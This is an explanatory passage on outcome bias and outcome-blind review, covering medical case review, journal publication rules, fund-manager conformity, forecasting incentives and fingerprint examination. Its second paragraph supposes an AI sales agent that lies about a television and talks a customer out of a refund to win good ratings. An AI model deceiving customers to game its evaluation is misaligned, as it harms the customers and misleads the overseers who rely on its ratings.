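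Luck is less of a problem for RLHS because it averages out over many simulations. Suppose an evaluator rates a doctor's choice 8 out of 10 whenever the simulated patient survives and 4 whenever the patient dies. Each rating shows outcome bias, but a treatment with a 90% chance of survival averages 7.6 and one with an 80% chance averages 7.2, so training still favours the better choice. This works only if the simulator has roughly the right odds. If it underestimates the better treatment's chance of survival at 75% and keeps the other at 80%, training will favour the worse one.

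Neither team tested a system that controls both the information and the result. For example, a sales agent might lie about the television and later handle the customer's complaint. An immediate rating would reward the lie, and a rating after the complaint could reward talking the customer out of a refund. An evaluator would need to get the product details from an independent source and rate the sales conversation before the complaint began.

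## What does hiding the outcome cost, and when should it be revealed?

Baron and Hershey could treat the outcome as irrelevant because they told their judges everything the decision maker knew. Real reviewers seldom know that much. If a medical file leaves out something the doctor saw, the patient's death may be evidence of it, and a reviewer who isn't told of the death lacks that evidence.

### What a result can still tell a reviewer

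Suppose that half of all decisions are good and half are poor, and that good ones succeed 80% of the time and poor ones 50%. Out of 100 decisions, 10 good ones and 25 poor ones will fail. If all we know about a decision is that it failed, the chance that it was good is 10/35, or 0.29, down from 0.50.

Now suppose that a reliable reviewer has already read the file without the result and put that chance at 0.90. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

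chance it was good = (0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.18 / 0.23 = 0.78

The failure still counts against the decision, but by 12 points instead of 21. A success would raise the 0.90 only to 0.94. Even these small changes assume that the file doesn't already explain the result. If it shows that the patient was desperately ill, a death is less surprising and should count less against the decision.

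If a reviewer has to call a decision either good or poor, learning the outcome can change the verdict only if the reviewer had put the chance that the decision was good between 0.38 and 0.71. A failure can reverse a favourable verdict when that chance was above 0.50, and a success can reverse an unfavourable one when it was below 0.50. But the outcome also swayed emergency physicians' ratings of borderline care, so a result can mislead reviewers in the same cases where it is most useful.

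Many results together are much stronger evidence than a single result. Suppose one doctor makes only good decisions, another makes only poor ones, and their patients are equally ill. If we see 16 successes in 20 decisions by one of these doctors, the odds are about 47 to 1 that this is the better doctor. A hospital should therefore still collect the results it hides from its reviewers.

### Should journals prefer surprising results?

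Journals have another reason to look at results, because they decide what other people read. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, ask what a journal should publish if its purpose is to help the public choose policies. Readers have limited attention, and publishing a result that wouldn't change what the public does uses up some of it with no benefit.

Suppose a government thinks the ideal rate for some tax is 20%, give or take 2 points, and a study estimates that rate with a standard error of 2 points. The government's belief and the study's estimate are equally precise, so the government should move halfway towards the estimate. An estimate of 26% would move the tax to 23%, and an estimate of 21% would move it to 20.5%. In the model, the harm from a wrong rate is the square of the error, so the expected benefit of publishing is the square of the change in policy,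 which is 9 for the first estimate and 0.25 for the second. If the attention the article takes up is valued at 1 on the same scale, the journal should publish only the estimate of 26%.

The cutoff here is an estimate 2 points away from 20%, which is one standard error and does not correspond to the usual 5% significance threshold. For a yes-or-no policy, the rule is one-sided. If a government won't start a job training programme without new evidence, the journal should publish results favourable enough to change that decision and leave out the unfavourable ones, which is the kind of selection registered reports are meant to prevent.

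Frankel and Kasy don't treat this as a defence of current practice. They prove that if publication depends on the estimate, readers can no longer take published estimates at face value. If the ideal tax rate is really 21%, the journal in the example would publish about 38% of such studies, and the published estimates would average 22.2%. Null results are also more valuable when more evidence is coming. A government that has read a precise study supporting 20% is less likely to be misled by a noisy study next year.

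The main model also leaves out researchers' incentives, so nobody in it hides a failed study or tries several analyses. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) adds researchers who choose their study designs to suit the journal's rule. Kasy (2021) notes that when the quality of submitted studies is uncertain, a journal might do better to favour *unsurprising* findings, because surprising ones are more likely to be wrong. Real reviewers don't seem to follow the model's rule, since the economists Chopra's team surveyed were harsher on null results that were surprising.

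A journal could also accept studies without seeing their results, then use the results to decide which articles to put on the cover or send to reporters. The main drawback in the model is that articles take up readers' attention, and an article that is only posted on a website takes up very little.

### Playing safe for the reviewer

People may decide differently if they know a reviewer will see what they did but not the result. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who cares only about looking competent.

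Suppose a fund manager has to bet on whether a share will rise or fall, and both are equally likely. Half of managers are able and half are weak, but none of them know which they are. A weak manager's hunches are random guesses. An able manager always recognises a share that is about to rise but can only guess about one that will fall. A hunch that the share will rise is therefore a sign of ability.

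If investors see both the bet and the result, a manager never looks less able for betting on a rise than for betting on a fall. When the share rises, investors think a manager who bet on a rise has a 2/3 chance of being able, and one who bet on a fall has no chance. When the share falls, they put the chance at 1/2 for either bet. Managers therefore bet on a rise whatever their hunch, so they are right half the time and investors learn nothing about them. If investors see only whether the bet paid off, managers do best by following their hunches, and they are right 5/8 of the time.

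So far this argument supports hiding the decision, but Prat also shows that hiding the *result* encourages conformity, because only the fear of being proved wrong deters managers from conforming. Suppose that able managers can also recognise 80% of the shares that will fall (any figure from 75% up works in Prat's model). A manager with a hunch that the share will fall can act on the hunch or bet on a rise to look able. The table gives the average probability that investors will then assign to the manager being able.

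| What investors see | Manager follows the hunch | Manager bets on a rise anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The bet and the result | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Only the bet | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Managers benefit from being honest when investors see the result, and they are right 70% of the time. If investors don't see it, managers have a reason to bet on a rise every time, and they are right only 50% of the time. An outcome-blind reviewer who sees only the decision is in the same position as investors who don't see the result.

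However, the reviewer usually sees more than the decision. If managers have to file the evidence behind their hunches, a reviewer can tell when a manager has acted against that evidence. Prat's objection is strongest when the evidence is hard to write down, such as a doctor's impression that a patient is sicker than her test results suggest. Prat also finds that experts conform less when they have some idea of their own ability.

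The real-world evidence is thin. Prat cites a finding that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though pension fund managers have to explain their strategies to professional clients. That fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

Showing the result doesn't always help either. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that an expert whose results are visible may choose the option most likely to prove right, even when being wrong about it would do far more harm than the opposite mistake. For example, a doctor who sends home every patient with a 5% chance of a dangerous illness will be right 95% of the time but will miss every case of the illness among them.

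### Rewarding the method or the result

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they decided, from outcome accountability, in which they answer only for results. Many psychologists prefer process accountability. In laboratory experiments, people who had to answer for results tended to think less carefully and were more likely to stick with failing investments. But most of these experiments lasted a single session, and the experimenters already knew the best way to do the task.

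Researchers compared the two in a harder setting, a ten-month forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015. All except a separate control group took the same 90-minute forecasting course and were then randomly assigned to one of three scoring schemes.

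The outcome group's score depended only on accuracy. In the process group, half of the score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from ratings by forecasters outside the group, who saw each participant's written reasons but not the participant's probability. These raters used the reasons to update their own forecasts of events that were still undecided, so their ratings were outcome-blind. A hybrid group's score weighted accuracy and process equally.

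| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often a reader of the reasons changed their own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

On this version of the Brier scale, where lower is still better, someone who always says 50% scores 0.50. The outcome group scored better than the process group, and its lead grew during the season. The gap between individual forecasters in the two groups was smaller, at 0.018, and was not significant on a second measure of accuracy. The process group wrote more persuasive reasons. But when readers changed their forecasts, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the reasons.

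The researchers think that people rewarded for results were freer to abandon methods that weren't working. A different process score might have done better, though this one was based on three years of data. The experiment also compared rewards and didn't test blindness, since everyone learned how the questions turned out. Forecasters who get more than 100 clear results in ten months can learn from them in a way that a chief executive who makes three big decisions in a decade can't. The hybrid looks like a good option for an organisation that needs both accuracy and clear explanations, since it came close to the best group on both.

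### Time and labour

Few studies have measured the resources that blinding requires, apart from those of central committees in stroke trials. One forensic agency tried having a second examiner check evidence without seeing the case information or the first examiner's notes. After ten cases, staff widely agreed that this had little effect on cost, staffing or examination time. But this was their opinion, not a measurement, and the agency only had to withhold documents, not edit them.

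Editing hospital records to hide the outcome would make reviews take longer. Suppose a hospital has 100 deaths to review, each review takes one hour, and cutting a record off at the decision takes half an hour. Ordinary review of the deaths takes 100 hours. Blind reviewers also need survivors' records, or they would know that every patient died. If the hospital adds 100 of those, it has 200 records that take an hour and a half each, for a total of 300 hours. In that time, three unblinded reviewers could each review all 100 deaths. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.3, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.56 for the average of three reviewers' ratings.

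The better use of the 300 hours depends on what the hospital wants to know. If it only wants to find the worst care among the patients who died, extra reviewers are more useful than blinding, as long as knowing of the death lowers every score by about the same amount and so doesn't change the ranking. If it wants to know whether the care met a standard, or whether survivors got better care, it needs the blind reviews, because extra reviewers won't remove a bias they all share.

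The main drawback of registered reports is delay. A team that wants to interview people after a flood may lose its chance while it waits for Stage 1 review. Reviewers also have to read the paper twice, though they may save everyone time if they stop a badly designed experiment before it starts.

### Judging first, then looking

A reviewer can recover much of the lost information by looking at the result after giving a rating. This is called staged unblinding:

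1. The reviewer reads the file without the result and records a rating, the reasons for it and a level of confidence.
2. Someone else freezes that record so that nobody can change it.
3. The reviewer learns the result.
4. If the reviewer wants to change the rating, they record the new one separately, with the reason and the evidence for it.
5. The organisation keeps both scores.

Forensic scientists have developed a detailed version of this called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, often smudged, with a clear print from a suspect. The suspect's print raises the same problem as an outcome does, because the examiner needs to see it, but seeing it can change how the mark looks to them.

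In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first examiner marked seven points on the fingerprint before the comparison, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print. FBI examiners went on to find features in the fingerprint that weren't there. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory later emphasized working in a fixed order partly because of this case.

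Other evidence also suggests that outside information can sway examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. *Cognitive Issues in Fingerprint Analysis* (Dror, Champod and colleagues, 2011) found that seeing a comparison print affected how experts analysed a mark, but also that experts disagreed with their own earlier analyses even when there was no comparison print.

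An older procedure, sequential unmasking, lets examiners revise their analysis however they like after seeing the suspect's print, provided they document the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, think this is too loose, because documenting a biased change only makes it easier to spot. They propose linear sequential unmasking, which limits revisions. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also ask examiners how confident they are in each part of their first analysis. They could then freely revise the parts they had marked as doubtful, but the laboratory could forbid changes to the parts they had called certain, or require a blind check by a colleague.

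### What fingerprint examiners changed

Ulery and colleagues recorded such changes by giving 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints each. The software showed the suspect's print only after the examiner had marked up the crime-scene print, then logged every revision. Examiners added or deleted minutiae (the points where ridges end or split) in 79.5% of comparisons when the two prints came from the same finger, and in 27.0% when they came from different fingers.

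Many of these revisions were useful. In 103 comparisons, an examiner first judged the crime-scene print good enough only to rule people out, but later correctly identified its source. Software that banned revising that first judgment would have blocked all 103 identifications. A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the responses and thought most of the changes were reasonable. The more worrying changes made up for a careless first analysis or, occasionally, added features that nobody could have found without the suspect's print.

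The examiner who made the study's one false identification also made the most extreme changes to the markup. The examiner first marked 17 minutiae, then, after seeing the other print, deleted 16, moved the remaining one and added 13. Ten other examiners saw the same pair, and none called it a match.

A log can therefore expose a very bad revision, but it's less clear that a laboratory could use one to choose which ordinary cases to recheck. In 72% of the comparisons that ended in an identification, examiners had changed minutiae in areas they had marked as clear, where they were supposed to be certain of every point. All but one of the 1,696 identifications were correct. If a laboratory required a blind check after every such change, its examiners would have to repeat about 1,200 comparisons to catch one mistake. It would do better to check only the most extensive changes, but one error is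 too little evidence to determine how extensive a change should trigger a check.

All 170 examiners worked in the fixed order, so the study can't show whether that order prevents errors. Nobody seems to have run an experiment to test this, with some examiners working in the fixed order and others seeing both prints from the start.

It's not always obvious what to reveal first, either. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement about abuse, given a video of the police interview, a transcript of it and the suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the video and leave the suspect's statement until last. Sixteen would start with the video and then read the transcript. Some thought the video was the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's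 emotions would sway them. With a medical record, the death clearly comes last, but a hospital would still have to decide when to show the reviewer the records from the days between the decision and the death.

Freezing a first rating may also make reviewers reluctant to change it. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students playing jurors tended to stick to their earlier tentative verdicts. The students may still have believed those verdicts were right, but a hospital could guard against reluctance by asking a second reviewer to assess any new evidence.

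### Which revisions to accept

Suppose a reviewer reads the cut record of the woman with pneumonia, gives Wednesday's decision to keep her on the ward 5 out of 6, and estimates her risk of dying at 15%. After learning that she died, the reviewer wants to lower the score to 3. Whether the hospital should accept the change depends on the reviewer's reason for it.

| Reviewer's reason | Should the hospital accept it? |
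|---|---|
| A nurse's note from Wednesday afternoon said she was confused, and the reviewer had missed it | Yes. The doctor could have read the note before deciding |
| The post-mortem found a second infection | Only if there were signs of it by Wednesday evening that the doctor should have followed up |
| Her risk now looks more like 40% | No, unless the reviewer can point to something in Wednesday's record. Otherwise this is hindsight bias |
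| She died, so she should have gone to intensive care | No. This is outcome bias |

One way to check a reason is to ask whether it would justify the same change if the patient had lived. The missed note would, because a doctor who overlooks a patient's confusion makes the same mistake whether or not the patient recovers.

The death could also reflect something the doctor saw but the file omits. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer should therefore be a little less sure that the decision was good. In the earlier example, the probability that it was good fell from 0.90 to 0.78, so a reviewer who drops to 0.50 has overreacted by 28 percentage points. A small loss of confidence justifies looking for the missing fact, perhaps by asking the nurses, but not marking the doctor down.

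Even if every revision is legitimate, the revised scores can be biased as a whole, because reviewers may search harder after a death. Suppose reviewers initially miss a real error in 10% of files, whether or not the patient lived. If they find 60% of these errors on rereading when the patient died, but only 20% when the patient survived, they will mark down six in every 100 doctors whose patients died and two in every 100 whose patients survived. All of these doctors made a real error, but those whose patients died were three times as likely to lose marks for it.

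The hospital can reduce this problem by having reviewers reread a sample of survivors' files just as closely. It can also add the missed note to the cut record and give it to a new reviewer who doesn't know the patient died. If the new reviewer also gives a 3, the note justifies the lower score. If the new reviewer gives a 5, the first reviewer was probably reacting to the death.

The hospital should reveal outcomes only after the reviewer has rated the whole batch of files, because a reviewer who learns that one doctor's patient died may judge that doctor's next file more harshly. The question of whether better care would have saved the patient can wait until then. The hospital should also tell its doctors that it will look at their results over many patients, so that a doctor who privately thinks a patient needs intensive care has less reason to make the choice that merely looks better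 on paper.
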